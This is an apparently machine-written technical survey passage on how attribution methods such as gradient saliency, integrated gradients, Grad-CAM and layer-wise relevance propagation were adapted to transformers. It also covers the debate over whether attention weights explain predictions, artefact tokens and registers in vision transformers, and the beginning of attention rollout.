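# Saliency and attribution methods for transformers: how gradient saliency, Grad-CAM and relevance propagation were adapted

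## The methods built for convolutional networks, and what transformers changed

An attribution method gives each part of a neural network's input a score for its contribution to one of the network's outputs. The parts may be pixels, image patches or pieces of words. The output is usually a logit, the raw score the network computes for a class (or, in a language model, for a possible next word piece) before turning its scores into probabilities. When an image classifier labels a photograph "gazelle", an attribution method returns one number per pixel, and a heatmap shows those numbers as colours over the photograph.

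Researchers developed the best-known attribution methods between 2013 and 2017 for convolutional neural networks, which then dominated image recognition. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image. Each filter produces a grid of responses called a feature map, and later layers filter the feature maps of earlier ones, so positions in the grid still correspond to positions in the image. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed the transformer for machine translation. A transformer mixes information between all parts of the input in every layer. It became the dominant architecture in language processing, and from 2020 it spread through computer vision as well. Existing attribution code often ran on transformers after a few edits, but whether the scores still meant what they had meant in a convolutional network depends on the method.

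### What attribution is for

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, list practical uses of attribution. A developer can debug a network by finding the inputs behind a wrong prediction. A doctor can check which part of a scan produced an image classifier's diagnosis and decide how far to trust the diagnosis. An analyst can look for rules the network has learned.

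Attribution only splits one prediction into per-feature amounts. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) distinguish it from interpretability, which they treat as a property of a whole model, and from causal analysis, which concerns what would happen if someone intervened on a feature in the world. Attribution methods can split the same prediction differently. In a comparison by Krishna and colleagues, which the paper cites, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 across six methods and four tasks. Sarpong and Commey trace much of this disagreement to mathematical choices that users rarely see, such as the reference input that a method compares with the real one, or the quantity that a backward pass must conserve. The formulas below show these choices. In each, $f(x)$ is the logit being explained and $x_i$ is one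 input value.

### Four methods that need only a gradient

Gradient saliency came first. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, $f(x)=w^\top x+b$, where the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given image a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function whose weights are the derivatives of the logit. A colour pixel has three values, so they took the largest derivative in absolute terms:

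$$M_{ij}=\max_c\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ijc}}\right|$$

Here $i$ and $j$ are the pixel's row and column, and $c$ is its colour channel. One pass of backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, produces the whole map. To test how well the maps localised objects, Simonyan and his co-authors converted them into bounding boxes for the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. Their top-5 error was 46.4% with a network trained without location labels, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which used such labels in training.

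A derivative measures sensitivity, which is not quite what a user wants from an explanation. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) point out that it shows which changes would make an image more or less car-like, while the user wants to know what in the image is evidence for a car.

Multiplying by the input moves closer to that. Gradient × input gives each value the score

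$$x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

which Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. In a linear model it is exact, since $x_iw_i$ is precisely what feature $i$ adds to the total. The price is that zero now has a special status. If black is coded as 0, a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background will never have the ball highlighted, as Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, observed. For a word piece, which enters the network as a vector of several hundred numbers, the usual score is the sum of these products over the vector.

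Both methods fail when the network saturates. Sundararajan and his co-authors give a one-variable example, $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU (the rectified linear unit, the standard non-linearity of convolutional networks) replaces negative numbers with zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1 the function climbs from 0 to 1, and after that it is flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so gradient saliency and gradient × input both assign nothing to the only variable there is. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the real one:

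$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

On the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying this by the distance, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which is how much the function rose. In general, the scores add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, the integral takes between 20 and 300 gradient computations.

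Integrated gradients needs a baseline input that represents the absence of features, usually a black image for vision and a zero vector for text. Sundararajan and his co-authors argued for the method from axioms because they thought experiments could not distinguish a bad attribution method from a badly behaved network. They presented it as the only path method that treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that other researchers had since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and it supplies four new sets of axioms that do single the method out within a class. Attribution methods can still disagree on simple functions. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients credits the whole result to $x_1$, while the Shapley value, an averaging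 rule from game theory, gives each variable half. Sundararajan and his co-authors concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

Saturation is one complaint about gradients and noise is another. Saliency maps tend to be speckled. SmoothGrad averages the maps of $n$ copies of the input, each with fresh random noise:

$$\hat M(x)=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}M(x+\varepsilon_k),\qquad \varepsilon_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

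Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10–20% of the pixel range worked well and that averaging more than 50 noisy copies hardly changed the maps. They conjectured that derivatives fluctuate sharply with changes to the image too small for a person to see, and plotted one pixel whose derivative did so. But they judged the maps by eye and left open whether some of the speckle accurately reflects how the network decides.

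These formulas require a function with derivatives and, except for plain saliency and SmoothGrad, an input value that can represent absence. None of them depends on convolution, and a transformer meets the formal requirements, so all four methods run on it unchanged.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM is much more closely tied to its architecture. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, wanted maps that were class-specific, meaning that a picture with a cat and a dog should give different maps for "cat" and "dog". They went to the last convolutional layer, reasoning that its features are the most abstract ones that still have a place in the image. Let $A^k$ be the feature map of channel $k$, with $Z$ positions. The first step averages the gradient of the logit over all of them, to get one weight per channel:

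$$\alpha_k=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Then the weighted maps are summed and a ReLU removes whatever is negative:

$$L=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_kA^k\Big)$$

The resulting map has the same resolution as the feature maps, 14 × 14 in the networks of the time, and software enlarges it to the size of the image. The ReLU removes regions that lower the score because they probably belong to other classes. Localisation got worse without it.

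A single weight for a whole channel makes sense if the channel responds to one kind of pattern wherever it occurs, as a convolutional filter does. For networks that average their last feature maps and feed the averages straight into a linear classifier, the formula reduces to class activation mapping (CAM), an older technique that required that architecture. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM put the wrong box around the object in 56.5% of cases when only the top prediction counted, compared with 61.1% for gradient saliency on the same network and 57.2% for CAM on its modified network. CAM did slightly better than Grad-CAM when the top five predictions counted.

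### Layer-wise relevance propagation

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) presents a method that does not start from derivatives. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the logit backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Each neuron's share is its relevance, $R$. The central requirement, called conservation, is that the relevances in every layer add up to the logit.

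$$f(x)=\dots=\sum_jR_j^{(l+1)}=\sum_iR_i^{(l)}=\dots=\sum_iR_i^{(1)}$$

For a linear layer the basic rule is proportional. Neuron $i$, with activation $a_i$, contributes $a_iw_{ij}$ to neuron $j$ in the next layer, and it gets back the same fraction of $j$'s relevance:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{a_iw_{ij}}{\sum_ha_hw_{hj}}\,R_j$$

In this example, a layer has two inputs, $a_1=2$ and $a_2=1$, and two outputs, A and B. The weights into A are 1 and 2, so A = 2 + 2 = 4. The weights into B are 3 and −1, so B = 6 − 1 = 5. If the logit is 1.5A + B = 11, then A has a relevance of 6 and B has a relevance of 5, and the rule divides them as follows.

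| | Contribution to A | Share of A's 6 | Contribution to B | Share of B's 5 | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Input 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 11 |

The total is still 11. Input 2 receives a negative share from B because it pulled B down.

Conservation alone does not guarantee a sensible answer. If we split B's relevance by the absolute size of the contributions, 6 to 1, the sum would still be right, but input 2 would appear to support B. Bach and colleagues make the same point with a similar counterexample, and state that LRP is a set of constraints that many different rules can satisfy.

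Two practical details recur in later work. First, a bias term takes a share of the relevance. If A had a bias of 1, its value would be 5 and its relevance 7.5, of which each input would still get 3 and the bias would keep 1.5. Second, the shares can become very large when the denominator is close to zero. If the contributions to B were 6 and −5.9, and B carried a relevance of 5, the shares would be 300 and −295. The epsilon rule adds a small constant to the denominator, which makes the shares smaller but absorbs some relevance. The alpha-beta rule instead divides relevance separately among the positive and negative contributions, weighting the two groups by factors that add up to 1.

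In the worked example, multiplying the gradient by the input gives the same numbers more quickly. The derivative of the logit with respect to input 1 is 1.5 × 1 + 3 = 4.5, and multiplying it by the input gives 9. For input 2 the derivative is 1.5 × 2 − 1 = 2, and the input is 1, so the result is 2. Shrikumar and colleagues proved that LRP with the basic rule equals gradient × input if all activations are piecewise linear, as ReLU is, and the biases count in the denominators, because the denominators then cancel from one layer to the next. LRP is a distinct method only where its rules depart from that case. Sundararajan and his co-authors objected that LRP can then give different scores to two networks that compute exactly the same function.

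How far the rule reaches depends on the form of the layer. Bach and his co-authors state that LRP applies directly when a neuron's activation can be written as

$$x_j=g_j\Big(\sum_ih_{ij}(x_i)\Big)$$

that is, as some function of a sum in which every term depends on a single input. Convolutions, pooling and ReLU fit. The one common layer that did not was local renormalisation, in which a neuron's output depends on the activity of its neighbours, and there they fell back on a Taylor approximation.

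### How researchers test the maps

Nobody knows the correct attribution for a real network, so tests of attribution methods are indirect. Some measure faithfulness, which is how well the scores match each input's effect on the output. Others compare the map with the regions a person marked in the image.

The perturbation test belongs to faithfulness. It removes parts of the input in the order of their scores and records what happens to the output. In the version of Samek and colleagues, the highest-scoring region goes first: the test overwrites 9 × 9 pixels with random values, then does the same to the next region, and so on for 100 steps, by which time about 16% of the image has gone. The result is the area over the perturbation curve,

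$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac1{L+1}\Big\langle\sum_{k=0}^{L}f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\Big\rangle$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ of the $L$ removals and the brackets denote an average over images. A larger value means that the score fell faster. On 5,040 images from each of three data sets, LRP beat gradient saliency and a third method, deconvolution. On one of the three, saliency did worse than removing regions at random. All five authors had also signed the paper that introduced LRP, though they argue that nothing in the test depends on conservation.

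In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) ran the test in two directions. Positive perturbation removes the highest-scoring parts first, so accuracy should collapse early if the map is good. Negative perturbation removes the lowest-scoring parts first, so with a good map accuracy should stay high for as long as possible.

The standing objection to these tests is that an image with parts removed is unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan et al. warned that a score may fall because the input is unusual, in which case the test measures that effect along with the importance of the removed pixels. The choice of fill (noise, black or a blur) therefore matters.

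Leave-one-out is simpler. It removes one part, leaves everything else in place, and takes the change in the output as that part's effect:

$$\Delta_i=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus i})$$

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) covered portions of an image and recorded how a convolutional network's output changed. This is an attribution method in its own right, but it is slow because each portion needs a separate run of the network. Later studies often evaluate faster methods by correlating their scores with the ones it produces. It misses redundant evidence. If either of two words would be enough for the prediction, removing one changes nothing, so both get a score of zero.

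The pointing game, which Selvaraju and colleagues adopted from Zhang and colleagues, compares the map with a human annotation. For a class present in the image, it finds the highest point of the map and counts a hit if that point lies on an annotated instance of the class. The score is hits divided by hits plus misses. Because only the peak counts, a map can score well even if it covers half the background.

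Comparison with segmentation masks uses the whole map. A threshold splits the scores into foreground and background, and the test measures how much the foreground overlaps the object as outlined by a person, for instance as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Chefer and colleagues made this one of their main benchmarks but granted that it is unclear whether a good map should cover the whole object or only the few spots that decided the label. Samek and colleagues had been blunter: "A heatmap is not a segmentation mask". Their example is a handwritten 3, which differs from an 8 by strokes missing on the left. A faithful map should mark that blank space, but a mask of the digit leaves it out. High overlap with a mask is therefore better evidence that a map finds objects than that it shows what the network used.

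### Inside a transformer block

A transformer works on a list of tokens, each of them a vector. For text, a tokeniser splits the sentence into word pieces and looks up a learned vector for each. For images, the Vision Transformer (ViT), introduced by Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cuts the picture into square patches, flattens the pixels of each patch into a vector, and multiplies it by a learned matrix. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels in patches of 16 × 16 gives 196 tokens. ViT then adds a learned position vector to each token, because the tokens would not otherwise show where each patch came from. It also puts an extra token at the front, the class token, written [CLS], which does not represent any patch. After the last block, the classifier uses only this token's vector.

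Between input and classifier lies a stack of identical blocks, 12 in the smallest ViT. With $z$ for the list of token vectors, one block computes

$$z'=\mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(z))+z,\qquad z''=\mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'))+z'$$

LN is LayerNorm, short for layer normalisation. It takes one token's vector, subtracts the mean $\mu$ of its coordinates and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, then applies a learned scale and shift:

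$$\mathrm{LN}(x)_i=\gamma_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta_i$$

*Layer Normalization* (2016) introduced LayerNorm, which normalises a vector using its own mean and spread. Before the scale and shift, it turns both (1, 3) and (2, 6) into (−1, 1), ignoring the tiny constant $\epsilon$. Convolutional networks more often used batch normalisation, whose mean and spread come from the training data. LayerNorm computes them separately for each example, which is why it suits sequences of varying length, according to *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026).

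Attention comes next. Three learned matrices turn each token into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key measures how well they match. Softmax, which exponentiates a list of numbers and divides by the total, turns one token's matches into attention weights that are positive and sum to 1. Matches of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The token's new vector is the average of all the values under those weights. For all tokens at once,

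$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. Dividing by its root keeps the products small; Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large ones push the softmax into regions where its gradient almost vanishes. Several such units, or heads, run side by side with their own matrices, eight of them in the original model, and a further matrix merges their outputs. Earlier networks had a softmax too, but only at the very end, where attribution methods could avoid it by explaining the logit. Here there is one inside every head.

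The "+ z" in the formula is a residual connection, which adds each token's old vector to the block's result. Deep convolutional networks already had these connections. The last component, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each token separately with two linear layers and a non-linearity between them. The original transformer used ReLU for this non-linearity, while ViT uses GELU, a smooth curve that resembles ReLU but dips slightly below zero for negative inputs (about −0.16 at −1).

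Compared with the networks for which Selvaraju, Bach and their co-authors wrote their methods, this block confronts an attribution method with four new conditions.

- Attention multiplies activations by activations, queries by keys and attention weights by values, where a convolution multiplies activations by fixed weights, and such a product does not fit the sum for which Bach and his co-authors stated their rule.
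- LayerNorm divides by a number that depends on the very input under explanation, which in convolutional networks had been the exception (local renormalisation) and in transformers happens twice per block.
- GELU lets negative activations through, whereas the LRP rule that Chefer and her co-authors took as their starting point assumes the non-negative ones that ReLU produces.
- There is no spatial feature map, only a list of tokens whose grid a programmer has to rebuild, and Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, count several places in the block from which one could take the vectors to fill it.

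## Gradients and raw attention weights as the first explanations (2017–2020)

Gradient saliency worked on transformers without change, but its output was harder to display for text than for images. A word piece is a discrete vocabulary entry, so it can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. Programmers therefore differentiate with respect to its embedding, the vector the model has learned for it. In the base version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that became a standard test case for text, an embedding has 768 coordinates. Backpropagation therefore returns 768 derivatives for each word piece, which must be combined into one number to draw a heatmap.

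With images there is a choice of where to stop. If $E$ is the matrix that turns a patch's pixels $p$ into its token, a gradient $g$ at the token continues to the pixels as $E^\top g$. For gradient × input the stopping point hardly matters, since

$$p\cdot(E^\top g)=(Ep)\cdot g$$

The pixel scores within a patch add up to the score of its token, if we ignore the bias and the position vector that ViT adds. The finer pixel map therefore only shows how each token's score is divided among its pixels.

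### One score from 768 derivatives

There are two common ways to collapse an embedding's gradient. One takes its length, $\lVert g\rVert$, which is the fastest rate at which the logit could change if the embedding moved in the most effective direction. The other takes the dot product $e\cdot g$ with the embedding $e$, which is gradient × input summed over the coordinates. They can disagree completely. Here are three tokens with the same two-dimensional embedding, (1, 1):

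| Token | Gradient | Norm | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, −3) | 4.24 | 0 |
| B | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 2 |
| C | (−2, −1) | 2.24 | −3 |

By the gradient norm, A matters most and B least. By the dot product, B supports the class, C opposes it and A contributes nothing. A's norm is large because the logit is very sensitive to changes in A's embedding along the direction (1, −1), but its dot product is zero because the embedding has no component in that direction. The norm does not show whether any real word lies in that direction, or whether a token supports or opposes the class.

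Integrated gradients also needs a baseline. Sarpong and Commey list the usual choices: the zero vector, the mean of the data, training samples, or a structured reference such as a paraphrase of the sentence. Neither the zero vector nor most points on the path to it are embeddings of actual words. BERT's mask token is an alternative that at least appeared in training. Position vectors cause a less obvious problem, because BERT adds them to the word embeddings and immediately applies LayerNorm. If the path shrinks the whole sum towards zero, LayerNorm undoes the shrinking, so the logit stays constant along almost the entire path and then jumps close to the baseline. A 50-step approximation of the integral can easily miss that jump. Interpolating only the word embeddings and keeping the position vectors fixed avoids this.

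Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, compared the options on BERT, a convolutional network and an LSTM (a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word). Their three tasks were inference between two sentences (e-SNLI), the sentiment of film reviews and the sentiment of tweets, all with words that people had marked as decisive. They scored each method on five properties: agreement with those marked words, faithfulness under masking in steps of 10% of the tokens, how well the scores predicted the model's confidence, and two kinds of consistency. The averages for BERT, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, include these:

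| Method | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.201 | 0.517 | 0.185 |
| Gradient saliency, norm | 0.781 | 0.687 | 0.696 |
| Gradient saliency, mean | 0.772 | 0.671 | 0.707 |
| Gradient × input, norm | 0.796 | 0.676 | 0.754 |
| Gradient × input, mean | 0.364 | 0.432 | 0.307 |
| Occlusion (leave-one-out) | 0.523 | 0.323 | 0.556 |
| LIME (a linear model fitted around the input) | 0.809 | 0.604 | 0.553 |

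Gradient methods came first or second on every task, and Atanasova and her co-authors recommended them. But how they collapsed the embedding dimensions into one score mattered more than whether they used saliency or gradient × input. The mean of gradient × input, which is the dot product divided by 768, did worse than random scores on film reviews. A likely cause is that positive and negative products cancel. Atanasova and colleagues instead suspected that averaging so many values smooths out the differences, but dividing by a constant cannot change a ranking. The architecture seems to matter too, since the same score reached 0.576, 0.662 and 0.613 on the convolutional network. This fits a 2022 proof that gradient × input loses relevance inside a transformer.

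Their results for guided backpropagation also suggest that ported code can run without having its intended effect. The method discards negative gradients wherever the network has a ReLU, but BERT's blocks use GELU, so there was probably almost nothing to discard. With the norm, it scored 0.782, 0.676 and 0.685, nearly the same as plain saliency.

### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights seemed to avoid these problems. The model already computes them, and each head gives one positive number per token, so researchers did not have to reduce an embedding vector to a single score or choose a baseline. They had been presenting attention weights as explanations since before the transformer, when recurrent networks used a single attention layer to weight the input words.

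In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights explain the predictions of pre-transformer networks. In these networks, a bidirectional LSTM turns each word into a hidden vector $h_t$, attention averages these vectors using weights $\alpha_t$, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. If the weights explain the prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

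In their first test, Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradient and by leave-one-out, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. Their gradient measure amounts to the absolute value of the dot product above. On IMDb film reviews, attention had an average τ of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with leave-one-out. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, both figures were around 0.1. When they replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65 on both data sets. They therefore attributed the low correlations to the LSTM encoder, in which each $h_t$ already contains information from other words, so the weight on position $t$ does not apply to word $t$ alone.

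The second test froze the network and changed only the weights. Shuffling them often made little difference. A search then looked for weights $\tilde\alpha$ as far as possible from the original $\hat\alpha$ that left the prediction almost where it was:

$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha,\hat\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat y(\tilde\alpha),\hat y(\hat\alpha)\big)\le 0.01$$

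JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are and cannot exceed 0.69. TVD, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of predicted probabilities. For many texts the search got close to the maximum JSD. In one negative review the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones "was", and the model's output was 0.01 both times. This can happen when two hidden vectors are nearly equal, because weights of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) then give nearly the same average. Hospital notes that mentioned diabetes were an exception, probably because a few words in them determine the prediction.

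Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the correlations but criticized the search for alternative attention weights, because it chose new weights for each text separately, while a real attention layer has to produce its weights for all texts from one set of parameters. They argued that finding some alternative was unsurprising when the average IMDb review has 179 words and the model predicts a single number. They also tested whether the tasks needed attention by fixing the weights to be uniform. Reasoning that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", they dropped the two news data sets, on which an LSTM with uniform weights performed almost as well.

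Next they trained a whole second model to match the first model's predictions while moving its attention away, by minimising $\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\Vert\alpha_b)$, where KL is another measure of distance between distributions. On all four remaining data sets they found models that predicted as well as the original, with an average JSD above 0.4. The alternative attention distributions were usually less extreme than those of Jain and Wallace.

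In their last test, they gave the weights to a simple network that processes each word without its context. The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST (film sentences) | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
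| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped more than any others except on anaemia, where the adversarial weights did equally well. So trained attention does pick out words that are informative about the task, but Wiegreffe and Pinter do not make the stronger claim that the LSTM based its prediction on those words. They distinguish a plausible explanation, which a person finds convincing, from a faithful one, and conclude that their adversarial models are a problem for anyone who treats attention as the only faithful explanation. The two papers therefore disagree less about faithfulness than their titles suggest.

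Neither paper tested a transformer, but Jain and Wallace's diagnosis can be argued to apply, since after one block every token vector is already a mixture of others. Transformers also add two difficulties. BERT's base version has 12 blocks with 12 heads each, so it produces 144 sets of attention weights per sentence, with no obvious one to show. Raw attention is also not class-specific, because the forward pass computes the weights without reference to any class.

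*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questioned why anyone seeking faithful scores for input tokens would use attention instead of saliency methods, which were designed for that purpose. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) considered only tasks where attention correlates well with feature importance, but still concluded from experiments with people that it did not work as an explanation for building trust and reliance. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) described the debate as unlikely to end soon.

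### Artefact tokens and registers

In computer vision, attention maps had a better reputation, largely because of DINO, a ViT trained without labels. The attention from its class token followed the outlines of objects. Its successor, DINOv2, was a stronger model, but its maps were worse, with bright spots on empty background. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues found the same spots in DeiT-III, which was trained on labelled images, and in OpenCLIP, which was trained on captioned images.

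In the largest DINOv2 model, the spots were outlier tokens, about 2.4% of the total, whose final vectors were roughly ten times as long as the rest. They appeared around layer 15 of 40, only after a third of the training, and on patches that closely resembled their neighbours. To see what these tokens contained, Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on single tokens. The classifiers recovered a patch's position in 41.7% of cases from an ordinary token and 22.8% from an outlier. Outliers were much better for identifying what the whole image showed. On a data set of aircraft types, accuracy was 79.1% with one outlier and 17.1% with one ordinary token. Darcet and colleagues interpret these results to mean that the model finds redundant patches, discards their content and uses the space for information about the whole image.

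Deep in the network, the token at a patch of sky has largely stopped representing the sky, so a bright spot there on a heatmap does not mean that the sky mattered. Any method that scores tokens at that depth and maps the scores back onto the image grid has this problem.

Darcet and colleagues fixed this by adding a few learned tokens, called registers, to the input as extra working space for the model and ignoring their output. One register was enough to remove the visible spots, but they used four. Retraining DINOv2 with registers raised its ImageNet accuracy from 84.3% to 84.8%. An algorithm that finds objects from the model's features located them correctly in 55.4% of images from one benchmark, up from 35.3%. The same algorithm did slightly worse with OpenCLIP's features after registers were added.

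In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found a way to avoid expensive retraining. In one OpenCLIP model, they traced the outliers to fewer than ten neurons in the MLP of a single layer. By copying each neuron's highest activation to a chosen position and setting its activation to zero elsewhere, they could move the outliers anywhere, including into an extra blank token outside the image. Switching the neurons off lowered ImageNet accuracy by about 20%, so the model depends on them. Jiang and colleagues also turned attention maps into object masks, and the cleaner-looking maps did not always give better masks. For DINOv2, the overlap with human masks was 38.3% without registers, 38.9% with the added blank token and 33.9% with trained registers, although trained registers gave the best pixel accuracy.

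It may not be a better explanation either. With registers, the attention output of the class token is a sum of two parts,

$$o_{\mathrm{CLS}}=\sum_{i\in\text{patches}}a_iv_i+\sum_{j\in\text{registers}}a_jv_j$$

where $a$ are attention weights and $v$ are value vectors, and a heatmap can show only the first. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, blocked one part at a time in the last layer of DINOv2. In the two smaller models the patches alone reproduced the full output almost perfectly. In the two larger ones they did not, and in the largest the registers reproduced it better. For one picture with a tidy attention map, the patch part was at right angles to the full attention output (a cosine similarity of −0.009). Lappe and Giese would rather build future models without registers, and also without the residual connection of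 the class token, which they found to have a similar effect. This is a more serious objection to attention maps than the bright spots were, since nothing in the picture gives it away.

Work from 2026 has complicated the original account. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, reproduced its main results but found that some bright spots in the attention maps of DINOv2's second-largest version did not correspond to long vectors. They also found outliers in small models, and outliers that carried different information in transformers that merge patches from stage to stage. The cause of the outliers remained an open question. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, proposed that the cause is "lazy aggregation", in which global attention and coarse training labels let the model use irrelevant background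 patches as a shortcut to the meaning of the whole image.

Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, disagree about what outliers contain and associate them with texture and background. They split the activations into simpler features and deleted the five most active ones, which changed the model's representation by 48% for registers and 0.3% for outliers. But deleting the five least active register features did almost as much damage. Their "outliers" are also just the 2.37% of tokens with the largest norms in DINOv2's small version, where neither Darcet and colleagues nor Baxevanakis and colleagues had found real outliers. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the tokens that spoil attention maps in large models. Designers have meanwhile adopted the fix, and *ViT-5* (2026) includes registers in its standard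 architecture, with their own position encoding.

### Attention weights inside other methods

Some researchers have kept attention weights as an ingredient. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, started from an existing method, Grad-SAM, that multiplies every attention weight by the gradient of the logit with respect to it and drops the negative gradients:

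$$M=\frac1{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}A^{lh}\circ\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^{lh}}\right)$$

Here $A^{lh}$ is the table of attention weights in head $h$ of layer $l$, and $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. The gradient makes the result class-specific. They then treated tokens as players in a game whose payoffs come from $M$, and computed Shapley values. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, they measured how much BERT's output for the class changed when they masked the highest-scoring tokens:

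| Scores | Average change |
|---|---|
| Raw attention, summed over layers and heads | 0.072 |
| Raw attention from the class token | 0.134 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.152 |
| Gradient-weighted attention from the class token | 0.227 |
| SHAP (approximate Shapley values of the input tokens) | 0.219 |

The method in the fourth row matches SHAP within the error bars and needs only one forward and one backward pass, while SHAP needs many runs of the model. Its improvement comes from the gradient and from reading only the class token's row, and the game theory adds nothing. When the payoff is a plain sum, a player adds the same amount to any coalition it joins, and Eggen and colleagues note that the Shapley values are then just the entries of $M$, rescaled. On short sentences, where they could compute exact Shapley values for the input, those values scored 0.301 and the attention version scored 0.209.

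They also added attention to concept activation vectors, which test whether a direction in the network's activations, such as one for "striped", raises a class's logit. Their variant computes this effect for each token and weights it by the class token's attention. No standard metric exists for such scores and they did not propose one, so it is unclear whether the weighting helps.

Gradients may also remove the bright spots. *DEX-AR* (2026) uses the gradients of attention maps to explain models that generate text about an image. In its side-by-side pictures, the raw maps have spots on the background and the gradient-based ones do not, because the gradient of the predicted word with respect to the attention weights at those spots is negligible. The paper infers that the artefact tokens do not drive the choice of words like "cat" or "horse". The evidence is a handful of images, and a negligible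 gradient at one attention weight does not show that a token has no effect on the output. When Jiang and colleagues switched off the neurons that create such tokens, their model lost a fifth of its accuracy.

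## Attention rollout and attention flow (2020)

Jain and Wallace had attributed the weakness of attention weights to encoders that mix the words before attention averages them. Every transformer block does this mixing. By the sixth block, the vector at the word "key" carries information from the whole sentence, so a large attention weight there does not show that "key" itself mattered. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a small transformer and found that its attention weights were almost uniform above the third layer. They proposed two ways of tracing the weights back to the input words, attention rollout and attention flow. Neither adapts an older method, since convolutional networks have no attention weights to trace. Both need a forward pass but no gradients.

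### How the two methods combine the layers

Both methods treat the network as a graph in which each token has one node at the input and another after every layer. Each node has an edge to every node in the layer below, weighted by the attention between them. Abnar and Zuidema average the attention weights across heads, so layer $l$ has a single matrix $\bar A^l$ whose rows sum to 1.

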